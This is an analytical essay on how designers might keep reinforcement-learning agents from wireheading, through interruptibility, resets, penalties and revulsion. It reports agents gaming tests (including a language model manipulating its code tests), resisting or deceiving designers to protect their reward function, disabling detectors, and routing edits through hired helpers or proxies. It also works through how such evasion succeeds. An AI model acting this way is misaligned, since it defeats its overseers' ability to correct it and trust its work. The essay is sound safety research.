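Orseau and Armstrong approached the problem through learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares's employer, presented their work in a blog post, *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), as a new approach to corrigibility. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down outdoors and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it, although its owners would prefer it to fetch boxes.

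Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if it still learns the behaviour that would be best if no one were ever going to interrupt it again. Q-learning is safely interruptible because its update rule uses the best action in the next situation, whether or not the agent gets to take it, so being forced to do something else doesn't distort the estimate. A similar algorithm called Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, so it learns to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change to Sarsa's update rule makes it safely interruptible too.

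In the counterexample, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the agent can stay in a safe state for a reward of 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8 in total. It can also move to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, which is worth 2 without interruptions, but an interruption there reduces the reward to zero. If interruptions occur at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that accounts for interruptions stays in the safe state.

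The proof doesn't show that a Q-learner would also tolerate resets. An interruption changes the agent's next action, which Q-learning's update rule doesn't use, but a reset changes the reward, which the rule does use. If stopping the clock leads to more steps with a reward of 10, and leaving it alone leads to steps with a reward of 1, a Q-learner that tries both will learn to stop the clock.

Two of the paper's other conditions also fit resetting badly. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have given the agent a correct reward function, but a reset is meant for cases where the agent has a wrong one. They also require interruptions to be partly random, at least at first, so that the agent explores enough. A reset at fixed times is a scheduled interruption, like one at 2 a.m. every night. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions to future work and say that these may need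 a completely different solution.

### Locking up the clock

If designers can't make an agent indifferent to the reset, they have to prevent it from changing the clock, the clean copy or the mechanism that copies it back. This again requires an inaccessible reward function, since the clean copy is the reward function. Yampolskiy expects hiding or hardwiring the function to work for early systems that are less capable than people. But a superintelligent system that could bypass the protection on its reward function could also bypass the protection on the clock.

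The lock would hold against weaker systems, but then it isn't obvious why anyone would want the reset, since designers could calculate every reward from the locked copy and never allow edits between resets. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly argues, based on experiments with language models, that wireheading calls for designs in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. The reset scheme deliberately gives agents that control for k steps at a time.

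Temporary edits may be useful. Everitt and colleagues note in their 2016 paper that some self-modifications are harmless or even helpful, such as those that speed up a calculation without changing the resulting behaviour. But a reset would discard good edits along with bad ones, and the agent would have to make the good ones again after each reset. It would be simpler to let the agent propose the change and have someone add it to the clean copy.

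A reset can serve as a second line of defence. If a lock is the reward function's only protection, any unwanted change that gets past it is permanent. If there is also a clean copy behind a separate lock, and only the function in use is altered, the change lasts only until the next reset. An agent that deliberately set out to wirehead would attack both the function and the copy, but many changes to a reward function are not part of such a plan.

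### Accidents, outsiders and programmers

Heinisch lists three ways in which an agent's utility function might change in memory: by accident, through programmers trying to correct a mistake, or in an attempt to wirehead. Resetting works best against accidents. Suppose a fault corrupts the reward function about once every thousand steps. Without a reset, the agent follows a corrupted function from the first fault onwards. If a reset restores the original function ten steps after each fault, the agent follows a corrupted one about 1% of the time. The agent isn't trying to make the fault happen again, so the argument about repeated edits doesn't apply.

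Resetting suits ignorant agents particularly well, because the danger is that they will change their reward function by accident, and they don't resist the reset. If the Mars rover damaged its reward function by driving into a rock, a reset would restore the function as long as the clean copy survived the crash. It wouldn't repair the rest of the computer.

Realistic agents need resets less, because they already have a reason to guard their reward function. Holtman's agent would act to block any outside process that might corrupt it. But he also imagines an "Unstoppable Weasel" that gets into the agent's computer and scrambles the reward function by chewing the wiring. The agent can't prevent this, and it won't repair the damage afterwards because it then judges everything by the scrambled function. Resetting the function from a clean copy kept in another building would repair it. A reset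 would also undo changes made by an outside hacker, as long as the hacker can't reach the copy and doesn't come back after every reset.

In another of Holtman's simulations, a "Bribal Cat" offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes the correction term from its reward function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. A reset would limit the harm from such a deal, but it would also make the agent willing to accept smaller bribes. The realistic chess agent loses 3.6 by its original standard if it makes the "return 1" edit permanently, but only 0.36 if the edit lapses after one move. An offer worth 0.5 would then be enough to persuade it.

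A reset also can't undo what the agent did during the window. Ten steps under the wrong function would lose a chess program the game, but they may be enough for a program that controls machinery or money to do permanent damage. The length of a tolerable window depends on how much damage the agent could do in it as much as on the break-even formula.

An automatic reset does harm when it undoes the programmers' own changes. If they correct a mistake in the function that the agent is using but forget to correct the clean copy, the mistake returns at the end of the window. In the grid with the rocks and diamonds, the original function was the faulty one, so repeated resets would have kept the agent collecting rocks.

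## How could an agent be made to find self-stimulation aversive?

None of the writers who mention revulsion explains how to build it, so the designs below are a reconstruction. Omohundro compares it to nausea, but a programmer would still have to decide what produces that effect. The aversion could be a penalty in the reward function, a reluctance the agent acquires in training, or a fixed rule that blocks certain actions whatever the agent values.

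### Penalty, training or rule

A penalty subtracts from the agent's reward whenever it tampers with its reward mechanism. *Satisfied, Not Solving* includes a small working example. Its agents can reset their internal needs, which brings reward without any progress on the task, and in some runs each reset incurs a fixed penalty. A penalty like this applies every time, so it doesn't weaken with experience.

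An aversion that comes only from training can wear away. Designers could let the agent attempt edits in a test environment, penalise each attempt, and then put the agent to work without the penalty. The agent would then have only a low value estimate for tampering, which rewarded tampering could raise. In the earlier example of a button that gives a reward of 10, two presses raised a trial-and-error learner's estimate to 1.9, above the 1 it expects from its task. If training has lowered the estimate to −20, the learner needs twelve presses instead of two to prefer the button. A standing penalty of 9.5 per press would keep the net reward at 0.5, so the learner would never come to prefer the button, however often it pressed.

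With a fixed rule, a separate program checks each action the agent selects and blocks any that would write to the reward function's memory. The agent still values editing the function just as much, so it will do so if the rule doesn't cover every method. This is close to Yampolskiy's inaccessible reward function, except that the restriction applies to the agent's actions instead of to the function.

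A rule does have the advantage of giving the agent no new aims, since the agent merely finds that certain actions fail. In a comment on *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions* (2022), a post by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, one reader says that not wanting something leads an agent to reject plans that involve it, whereas wanting to avoid it can lead the agent to make new plans. An agent that loses reward whenever something stimulates it may take precautions against stimulation, including some that its designers would dislike.

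### What would trigger the aversion?

Omohundro and Tyler both imagine an aversion that starts when the system thinks about the change. Other triggers are possible, and this one is the hardest to detect.

| Trigger | How to recognise it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making the edit | Compare the reward function in use with a clean copy | Misses input tampering |
| Stimulating the reward signal | Recompute the reward from a separate record and look for a mismatch | Needs a record that the agent can't falsify |
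| Planning to do either | Search the agent's plans for steps that alter the reward mechanism | Needs plans in a readable form |
| Being in the stimulated state | Watch for reward that is unusually high or constant | Also reacts to honest success |

Comparing the reward function with a clean copy detects an edit only after the agent has made it. To impose the penalty before an edit takes effect, a program would have to watch for attempts to write to the function's memory. Neither method detects changes the agent makes to its sensors.

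Self-stimulation is easy to detect if designers already know every route to it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tampering is one of seven numbered actions, so the program only has to check whether the agent chose that one. A real agent may find a route its designers didn't anticipate. The chess agent's designers could recompute each result from the server's record of moves, and penalise the agent if its sensors show a win when the record shows a loss. But a record reliable enough for this check could supply the reward directly, and then altering the sensors would gain the agent nothing.

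Detecting a plan is feasible if the agent plans by explicit search. The chess agent might list candidate commands and predict their effects, and a checking program could reject any command that leads to a different reward function. Most learned systems don't store their plans so explicitly. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI designs, discusses agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it. He expects such a model to be a mess of unlabelled items that refer to one another. He suggests finding the item that stands for the reward signal itself and locking its desirability to neutral, but he adds "somehow", because this would take tools for reading the model that he doesn't describe.

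To make an agent find self-stimulation aversive, designers would lock the value it assigns to self-stimulation at a strongly negative level. Locking that value at neutral would remove the attraction without creating an aversion. The neutral setting seems safer because it gives the agent no reason to avoid everything connected with its reward signal, but it would still allow tampering that serves some other aim.

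An aversion to the stimulated state could be something like boredom. Brian Tomasik (2014) argues that reinforcement learners will tend to wirehead unless they have boredom or diminishing returns. If each repetition gives less reward than the one before, pressing the same lever soon stops being worthwhile, and no program has to identify the lever. But a chess program with this design would also get less reward from each successive win. And if boredom is part of the reward function, an edit to that function can remove it.

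Designers who train an aversion don't fully control what triggers it. Byrnes describes a learning process that has no knowledge of the world and uses rules of thumb to adjust the agent's desires when reward differs from what the agent predicted. For example, it might change the value of whatever the agent is representing at that moment. If the penalty arrives only when an inspector discovers the edit, the agent could become averse to inspectors but not to making edits.

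### How strong must a penalty be?

The following figures are again illustrative, and no published source sets a strength for revulsion. The task pays 1 per step. An edit takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing, and then pays R per step for ever. The agent is hedonistic and pays a single penalty P when it makes the edit. It values working at 1/(1 − γ) and editing at γR/(1 − γ) − P, so the penalty deters it only if

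P > (γR − 1)/(1 − γ)

With R = 10 and γ = 0.99, working is worth 100 and the edit is worth 990 before the penalty, so the penalty P must exceed 890 to deter the edit. With γ = 0.999, P must exceed 8,990. The more patient the agent, the more future reward a single penalty has to outweigh, and without discounting, no finite penalty is enough. This is awkward because designers want patient agents for long tasks.

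The required penalty, P, also grows with R. In the *AIXIjs* grid, where the false reward is about 10¹⁶, P would have to be about 10¹⁸ at γ = 0.99. If the signal is capped at 1 and the chess agent earns 0.5 per step by playing, a penalty of about 49 is enough at the same discount.

The penalty must be even larger if the detector misses some edits, because the agent multiplies the penalty by the probability of being caught. If the detector catches half of all edits, the penalty has to double from 890 to 1,780. If it catches one in a hundred, the penalty has to be 89,000.

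Designers could penalize the agent for every step it spends with the edited function, instead of just once. The edit stops being worthwhile when the penalty per step, p, exceeds R − 1/γ. This threshold is just under 9 for both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, so the designers don't need to know how patient the agent is. But the penalty has to continue for as long as the edit does, so the detector must keep working while the agent has a strong incentive to disable it.

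Other agents need a much smaller penalty. The ignorant chess agent was indifferent to making the edit, so even a penalty of 0.01 would deter it. That works only if the agent can tell that the action incurs the penalty, and it wouldn't prevent accidents like the Mars rover's. A trial-and-error learner doesn't calculate the future gain before its first edit, so a modest penalty may deter it if the pain comes before the reward. Once it has spent a long time with the edited function, its estimates will include the later reward, and the penalty must be about as large as for a hedonistic agent.

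### Combining a penalty with a reset

A reset limits how much reward the agent can gain from a single edit, so the penalty for editing can be smaller. If the edit lapses after 10 steps and rewards are not discounted, the agent gains 9 extra reward on each step and loses 1 while making the edit, a net gain of 89. Any penalty above 89 makes the edit a net loss.

In the earlier formula for repeated edits, the penalty P acts as additional effort. Repeating the edit is worthwhile only when k(R − 1) > c + P, so a penalty of 1 has the same effect as one more step of lost work. Designers can therefore use a penalty to deter an edit that they can't make slower. The agent incurs the penalty each time it repeats the edit, which also answers the objection that it can string temporary edits together.

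| Discount factor γ | Penalty needed if the edit is permanent | Penalty needed if it lapses after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 51.8 |
| 0.99 | 890 | 84.2 |
| 0.999 | 8,990 | 88.5 |
| No discounting | No finite penalty is enough | 89 |

With the reset, the agent's patience hardly matters, and a penalty of 90 would deter every agent in the table. This is the best reason to use the two remedies together. Neither works well alone against a hedonistic agent that can make edits quickly.

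As with resets alone, the result depends on R being capped. The signal's range must also be wide enough for the penalty. If the signal can't fall below −10, a single step can impose a penalty of only 10, and designers would have to spread the rest over later steps.

Spreading the penalty over several steps creates another problem, because the edit may erase whatever is still due. If the edited function returns 10 whatever happens, it also returns 10 on the steps when the rest of the penalty is due, and a hedonistic agent will anticipate this. The original function must therefore impose the whole penalty before the edit takes effect, or a separate program must subtract it from the reward function's output. *Satisfied, Not Solving* used a separate channel. It subtracted the penalty from the task reward, while tampering affected only the reward for satisfying needs, so pressing the button couldn't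 cancel the penalty. In a small grid solved exactly, the best policy stopped tampering once the penalty per press exceeded 0.0114 in one setting and 0.035 in another. These thresholds are low because the needs refilled slowly and the total reward for satisfying them was capped.

The agent must also be unable to stop the clock without losing a lot of reward. Suppose that disabling it takes 100 steps and γ is 0.99. An agent that does this first and then makes a permanent edit gains about 262 compared with working, so a penalty of 90 for the edit no longer deters it. Disabling the clock and overwriting the clean copy each need their own penalty, which means a detector has to recognise those actions too.

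### Avoiding the first experience

A trial-and-error learner may need an aversion only temporarily. It is not drawn to an act it has never performed, so if something keeps it from wireheading at the start, reward never reinforces the behavior. By the time the aversion fades, the learner may have other aims that wireheading would harm.

Turner makes the main part of this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), although he doesn't recommend revulsion. In his view, reward strengthens the processes in the agent that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. Later the robot learns that the button delivers the reward. Its training hasn't strengthened any habit of choosing actions *because* they lead to reward, so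 this knowledge alone gives it no reason to seize the button. If it can also foresee that pressing the button would make it press more and collect less rubbish, it has a reason not to press it.

Value iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, may seem to contradict this. It repeatedly updates its estimate of each state's value using the values of the states that can follow. If a drug on the other side of the world brings an enormous reward, that reward eventually raises the estimate for the agent's present location, and the agent sets off to get the drug. Turner replies that such guarantees don't apply to agents that learn by acting in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so nobody would build a capable agent that explores so thoroughly.

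He also considers an agent that presses the button early by accident, and accepts that this would make it more likely to press again. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model the effects of pressing it, which he compares to keeping cocaine away from a baby. When the reward mechanism is inside the agent, though, designers may not be able to put it out of reach, and an early aversion could serve the same purpose.

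Such an aversion would protect the learner for only a limited time. If the learner in the button example tries the button by chance once every thousand steps, it prefers the button after about 2,000 steps without an aversion and after about 12,000 with a starting estimate of −20. Making the approach painful could protect it for much longer. If an edit takes five painful steps in a row, and the learner takes each one by chance once in a hundred opportunities, it completes the edit about once in ten billion attempts. Welch's pain sensors would work this way on a machine that explores at random.

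Human behaviour seems to offer some support for the argument. Most people have never tried heroin and don't want to, although they know it would feel extremely good. They expect that they would lose their money, their home and the people they care about if they became addicted. But they can also see what has happened to addicts, whereas an agent that trains alone has no such examples. Some of the resistance may also be inherited. Tomasik points out that if a drug is common enough in an environment, evolution will eventually favour organisms that don't find it very rewarding. Some people do become addicts, so the human case gives at most moderate confidence that other aims will prevail.

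Byrnes extends the argument to agents that plan with a learned model. He distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent wants more reward other things being equal, from a strong drive, in which it wants nothing else. He thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive. Learning gives some credit to the reward signal itself, but also to food, friendship and everything else that comes with reward.

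How much credit the signal gets depends partly on timing and on which explanation the agent learns first. If credit goes mostly to things that come slightly before an unexpected reward, the signal arrives too late to get much of it. The order of learning matters too. For example, a child learns that eating sweets predicts a pleasant experience, and later learns that certain brain signals predict the same experience. By then the child's prediction is already accurate, so there is no error to correct and no new desire forms. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers". It suggests that designers should teach the task well before the agent learns how its reward mechanism works.

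A single direct experience could undo that protection. If an agent expects no reward from stimulation and receives a reward of 10, the prediction error is large and learning starts again. *AGI and Wireheading*, a post on the forum of the AI company Numenta, explains the same danger through the basal ganglia, brain structures that help to select actions. Before a person first tries wireheading, the prospect of feeling good attracts them only weakly, and concern for their family can outweigh it. After one experience, the basal ganglia constantly push the thought of wireheading forward. The post predicts that a "baby" AI with easy access to its reward channel would try wireheading immediately and then do nothing else. Early protection is therefore more important, but it must not fail even once.

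Turner's argument has drawn much disagreement. A 2024 forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner later added a note that his post is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly from reward without a model of the world. He also accepts that AIXI, an idealised agent that explicitly maximises reward, would wirehead. The hedonistic agent would too, even if it had avoided wireheading early on, because it can calculate the value of an edit it has never made.

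Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the post favourably, stresses that it doesn't rule out agents that seek reward. He cites Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model that manipulated the tests on its code, and thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner replies that his original claim was never about specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task without doing what its designers wanted. A reader commenting on the follow-up doubts that o3, an OpenAI model, would short-circuit its reward if it could, but worries that models intent on completing tasks at all costs could become unsafe for similar reasons. Turner's distinction is fair, and it narrows what early avoidance can achieve, because an agent that never touches its reward function may still learn to tamper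 with the evidence about its work.

A trained aversion also may not keep pace with an agent's other values. In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Turner compares a baby that likes juice with an AI that has learned not to kill. The baby first learns to drink juice in front of it, then to turn towards juice nearby, then to go and find some. Each success strengthens the habits that led to it, until liking juice becomes part of the baby's planning. Avoiding a forbidden act doesn't build up like this, so he expects the prohibition to stay "stubby" and the agent to find ways around it in pursuit of its other values.

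One reply is that the difference depends on how much the agent's choices affect the outcome. An agent that can easily stay far away from the forbidden act gets the same result whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. A positive value for juice would stagnate too if the agent always carried a juice dispenser. On this account, a successful aversion to wireheading would almost never be exercised, because the agent would never come close to wireheading. That is tolerable if the aversion only has to last until other values take over, but it is a poor basis for permanent protection. Turner calls his views here guesses and intuitions, and he gives no experimental support for them.

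### What too broad an aversion would block

Designers could widen the aversion to cover routes they haven't thought of, but many useful actions resemble tampering. Suppose dust covers a robot's camera and the reward function no longer registers most of its successes. Cleaning the lens changes the input to the reward function and raises the reward, which is what a detector of input tampering would be built to flag. A robot with a strong aversion to such changes would leave the lens dirty. It might also avoid running diagnostics on its own sensors.

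A large penalty makes such false alarms very harmful to the agent's total reward. With a penalty of 890, one false alarm every 890 steps cancels everything the agent earns at 1 per step. If the alarms occur only while it works, it does better by doing nothing. With a 10-step reset and a penalty of 90, it takes nearly ten times as many false alarms to make the agent stop working. Combining the remedies therefore reduces both the penalty and the harm from a poor detector.

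An aversion to *thinking* about changes creates a more serious problem. Omohundro expects capable systems to examine themselves in detail before they modify anything, because a change that subtly altered their goals could make them behave badly, by their present standards, for the rest of their existence. A realistic agent rejects a harmful edit by working out what the edit would do. If working that out is aversive, the agent loses this protection and may accept a software update without looking for hidden effects on its reward function.

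Learning also changes the agent. A trial-and-error learner alters its value estimates at nearly every step, so a detector that can't distinguish those estimates from the reward function would penalise it for learning. A ban on all changes to an agent's code would also rule out the self-improvement that Omohundro describes. Tomasik starts with a design in which the agent's actions can't alter its beliefs or utility function, but he then concedes that an AI would have to modify itself to become more intelligent, so those parts couldn't stay untouched for ever.

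The aversion's trigger determines whether the agent resists correction by people. If the agent is penalized only for making an edit itself, it has no reason to stop its programmers from making one. If it is penalized whenever the reward function differs from the clean copy, a correction by its programmers brings the same penalty as its own edit would. At γ = 0.99, all of its future work is worth 100, so it would give up all that work to guard its reward function and avoid a penalty of 890. Penalizing only the agent's own edits avoids this conflict, but it leaves the agent free to have someone else make the edit.

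Designers might exempt authorised changes, for example by requiring a password from the programmers. The detector would then depend on keeping that password from the agent. Byrnes expects that a capable agent would, by default, sabotage the process that updates its desires to preserve its present aims. As a more ambitious alternative, he suggests finding the agent's concept of that process continuing undisturbed and setting its desirability extremely high, so that the agent wants people to be able to correct it. As with locking the reward signal to neutral, designers would first have to find the right concept in an unlabelled model.

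## Can an agent get round its own revulsion?

A hedonistic agent can get round its revulsion whenever some route to an edited reward function doesn't trigger it. A larger penalty won't help, because the agent never incurs it on that route. For example, the agent from the penalty calculation gets a reward of 1 per step from its task and would get 10 from the edited function, with γ = 0.99. Its designers have set a penalty of 900 for making the edit, just above the 890 needed to deter it.

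In an extended version of the example, the agent also has two routes that carry no penalty. It can spend 20 steps getting another program to make the edit, or 50 steps disabling the detector that imposes the penalty and one more making the edit itself. It earns nothing during those steps. After any edit, it neglects the task and earns only 0.2 per step by the original standard. These figures are also invented.

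| Choice | Steps without reward | Penalty | Value to a hedonistic agent | Value to an ignorant agent | Value to a realistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 0 | none | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Make the edit | 1 | 900 | 90 | −801 | −880 |
| Get another program to make it | 20 | none | 818 | 82 | 16 |
| Disable the detector, then make it | 51 | none | 599 | 60 | 12 |

The hedonistic agent gets the other program to make the edit. A penalty of nine million would not change that choice. The agent would accept any penalty-free route of up to 229 steps.

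The ignorant agent keeps working only because the other routes take time. It expects to work as well as ever after the edit, so it would be indifferent to an offer from another program to make the edit without taking any of its time, say as part of a software update. The realistic agent foresees that it would neglect its task after the edit, so it would keep working even if there were no penalty.

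### Hiring a third party

Tyler's objection that the agent will hire a third party needs four premises:

1. The agent wants what the edit would bring.
2. Its revulsion covers only edits that it makes itself.
3. Some other person or program can make the edit and will agree to do so.
4. Getting them to do it costs the agent less than the edit brings.

All four can hold for a hedonistic agent, but the first fails for a realistic one. A trial-and-error learner must first discover that approaching a helper leads to the reward. A helper could teach it this by making the edit unasked, because the reward would raise the learner's estimate of the value of whatever it had just been doing.

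An agent can hire a helper only if it can reach one. The superintelligence Tyler has in mind would presumably find someone to hire. The chess agent can only send strings through a text interface, so it can get help only if a person or program at the other end acts on its messages.

Hiring a helper is also risky for the agent, because whoever edits the reward function could make it return 0 forever. But the possible gain is so large that, in the example, the hedonistic agent would still prefer to hire a helper with only a one-in-eight chance of doing the job properly.

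### Building a proxy

An agent that doesn't trust outsiders can build its own helper. Omohundro suggests that a system with a revulsion to changing its machine code might build improved copies of itself, or put new algorithms into external "assistants" and use them when it needs a calculation. It might also build an interpreted layer, a program that reads instructions from stored data and carries them out. The system could then keep its improved algorithms in this layer without changing its machine code, much as a spreadsheet user can change every formula without changing the spreadsheet program's code.

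Omohundro's argument assumes that an improvement is worth as much to an agent in a proxy as in the agent itself. This is true of a better algorithm, which gives the same answers wherever it runs, but only partly true of reward. If the agent builds a copy whose reward function always returns 10, the copy gets 10 per step and the original still gets 1. A hedonistic agent that counts only its own reward gains nothing unless the copy then edits the original's function. Proxies therefore work better for self-improvement, which he was discussing, than for wireheading.

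An interpreted layer is more useful to a wireheading agent. Suppose the chess agent's reward function looks up the points for a win, a draw and a loss in a settings file. If the agent changes all three to 1, a loss scores the same as a win, but the function's code still matches the clean copy. This edit would not trigger an aversion to changing code. Designers could add the settings file to the comparison, but they would also have to add all other data that determines how the function scores a game.

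Proxies also make it harder to tell whose edit it was. If the revulsion covers edits "by the agent", designers must decide whether this includes edits by a program the agent started, by another program which that one started, or by a contractor the agent emailed. The computer's log may show which program wrote to the reward function's memory, but it won't show why a contractor ran that program.

### Removing the revulsion first

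Instead of finding a helper, the agent could remove the revulsion and then make the edit itself. Whether this works depends on where the penalty is implemented. If it is part of the reward function, deleting it is itself an edit to that function and incurs the penalty of 900, so the agent gains nothing by removing it first. If a separate program subtracts the penalty, disabling that program isn't an edit to the reward function, so the agent can do it without being penalised.

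Designers could attach a penalty of 900 to disabling the detector as well. The route would then be worth about 49 to the hedonistic agent, less than working. But the penalty must come from the detector before it stops running or from a second detector, which the agent could also try to disable. Adding detectors only lengthens the route unless the agent can't reach the last one.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised this kind of layering in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), years before anyone proposed revulsion against wireheading. He discusses "injunctions", rules that mark an action as one to avoid without working out its consequences each time. People often want to strengthen such rules by declaring them unconditional, stacking them, or writing further rules to protect them. Yudkowsky answers that none of this makes a rule in an AI any stronger, and that the idea of a "strong"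 thought comes from human psychology.

This is too sweeping for penalties, since a penalty of 900 deters an edit that a penalty of 800 would not. Once the penalty is large enough to deter the edit, though, he is right that making it larger adds nothing and that only the range of routes it covers matters.

Yudkowsky does see a use for injunctions in a young AI that can't yet predict what its actions would lead to. The ignorant agent is like this, and it would also have no motive to remove the rule. He is less hopeful about an AI whose aims have already gone badly wrong, because it probably won't care what injunctions its programmers gave it. An AI whose aims are still good probably doesn't need injunctions, but it may agree to keep them as a safeguard against a later version of itself that goes wrong. A realistic agent could accept a revulsion for the same reason, but the revulsion would then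 have to survive the later version's attempts to remove it.

### Are the objections to a lock also objections to revulsion?

Yampolskiy thinks revulsion has much the same faults as an inaccessible reward function: the agent loses capability, it can get round the revulsion directly or through a third party, and the designers come under pressure.

A revulsion causes most of the same loss of capability as a lock. It does allow an edit whose benefits exceed the penalty, which a lock does not. But in the example, wireheading gains the agent 890, so any penalty large enough to deter it also deters every useful edit that gains less. A change to the reward function that let the agent do twice as much work would gain it only 98. The loss may still be modest. Yampolskiy himself notes that people have no direct access to their DNA or their neurons but can choose goals at the level of ideas, which might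 explain how well they adapt. An agent with a revulsion against editing its reward function could likewise still choose new intermediate goals.

The two remedies differ mainly in how they affect the agent's wish to edit its reward function. A lock leaves that wish intact, so a hedonistic agent would gain a great deal from any weakness it found. A revulsion is meant to weigh against the wish. If the penalty applied on every route, the edit would be worth 90 at most, and the agent would prefer to work even if the reward function were unprotected. Greater intelligence would make a lock easier to break but would not change this preference.

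But the agent also has to believe that every route is penalised. It still prefers 10 per step to 1, and the penalty applies only to the routes its designers thought of. Suppose it can spend 20 steps looking for an unpenalised route and, if it finds one, has the edited function from then on. Looking is worthwhile if it expects even a 3% chance of success. Revulsion with gaps therefore leaves a hedonistic agent about as keen to search as a lock does, and Yampolskiy's comparison is fair for any version designers could realistically build from a list of forbidden acts.

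If the revulsion covers only the agent's own edits, a hedonistic agent could try to get its designers, like any other third party, to make the edit for it by asking, deceiving or threatening them. Yampolskiy warns, in a passage on punishment, that trying to take away points a system has already accumulated might provoke a dangerous defensive reaction. This is a reason to impose the penalty automatically, because the agent would gain by deceiving or stopping an inspector who deducts points by hand.

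### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a more general pattern that includes these ways round a revulsion. When programmers forbid the action that an AI ranks highest but leave its goal unchanged, the next-best action is often very similar and just outside the ban.

In the article's main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 for that, so it plans to use cocaine. They add more drugs to the list, and it starts thinking about how to invent an unlisted one. When they broaden the penalty to cover any drug that the AI administers by force, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin. When they ban that too, it plans to pay people to do it. The last two plans match Omohundro's proxy and Tyler's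 third party, although the example has nothing to do with wireheading.

A reader's comment on the Less Wrong post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a real case involving Eurisko, which Lenat also used to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships out of battle as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's heuristics led it to use warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with them. From 1982 the organisers made swapping slower. According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. One loophole favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

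Arbital lists three conditions under which the pattern is likely, and they help to show which agents it affects.

An AI can get round its revulsion only if it is searching for whatever best meets some criterion, because such a search can move from a blocked action to a similar one. A hedonistic agent finds the similar action by planning, while a trial-and-error learner finds it more slowly, by chance. A realistic agent also searches, but it never ranked editing its reward function highly, so forbidding the edit doesn't redirect its search. Making the revulsion a principle that the agent cares about, rather than a penalty, may not avoid the problem. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, which favours motives of this kind, concedes that an agent with some long-term goals might still go wrong by finding a strategy compatible with its principles.

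The range of possible actions must also be too complicated for designers to describe completely. Designers who want to keep a program out of the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that no other square serves the same purpose, but they can't check every way a program connected to the internet might get its memory changed.

Finally, the pattern arises only when the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. A chess program doesn't need endless corrections to its idea of good play, because the rules define a win exactly. This condition matters most for revulsion, because "the reward function in use matches the clean copy" is also an exact definition. Designers might therefore escape the pattern for edits to the reward function by forbidding any mismatch instead of listing forbidden acts. They have no equally exact test of whether a camera shows the world as it is, so input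 tampering would remain a problem.

Arbital's own remedy is to approve a limited set of strategies instead of banning bad ones. The chess agent's interface could accept only legal moves, so the "return 1" command would do nothing. This is easy in chess, but an agent with a more open-ended job would often need to do things that nobody had approved.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests letting the agent work out the general rule behind a series of bans. If its owners forbid a cleaning robot to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, it should infer that it shouldn't break vases. Designers could similarly penalise the agent for editing its scoring directly, hiring someone to edit it, or changing the settings file, and hope that it learns to avoid all changes to its scoring. The post warns that the agent might learn to manipulate people instead. A hedonistic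 agent could also draw the wrong lesson, because the examples would also fit the rule "avoid the routes that the designers know about".

In a comment on the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls designs that maximise one thing and rule out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty "totally doomed", so he doubts that anyone will build them. A hedonistic agent with an added revulsion is a design of this kind.

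### Making the aversion cover the outcome

The obvious reply to Tyler is to penalise any change to the reward function, whoever makes it. The new rule subtracts 900 if the function in use starts to differ from the clean copy, rather than only if the agent makes the edit.

In the example, the value of getting another program to make the edit then falls from 818 to about 74. The agent must also incur the penalty if the detector stops working, since otherwise it would disable the detector first. With both rules in place, the agent's best choice is to do its work. The new rule also covers slow changes, because a comparison with the clean copy would register even a small one. By contrast, Yampolskiy observes that most people object to someone else changing their values directly but usually don't mind when advertising does it gradually.

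The new rule closes a gap, but it also changes what the agent has reason to do. An agent that dislikes *making* edits to its reward function can satisfy that dislike by doing nothing, whatever other people do to the function. If it instead dislikes the function *being different*, it has a preference about the state of the world and may have to act to satisfy it. This gives it a reason to guard the function against faults and hackers, which is useful, but also against its designers.

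The aversion gives a hedonistic agent a new reason to resist correction. Without the aversion, it would not object to a correction that left its reward at 1 per step. The designers would be fixing its wireheading by making it resist correction, as realistic agents already do.

An agent averse to any difference would also resist changes that a realistic agent would accept, such as a faster way of calculating the same rewards. The realistic agent has no objection to this change because the result rates well under its present function. Everitt and colleagues point out that a utility function could penalize every self-modification, but that it may be hard to exempt only the beneficial ones.

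Tyler might not mind the resistance. His preferred solution is an agent that doesn't want to modify its goals and actively defends them, and an agent with an aversion to the outcome comes close to that. Defending the goals is an advantage only if the designers got them right the first time.

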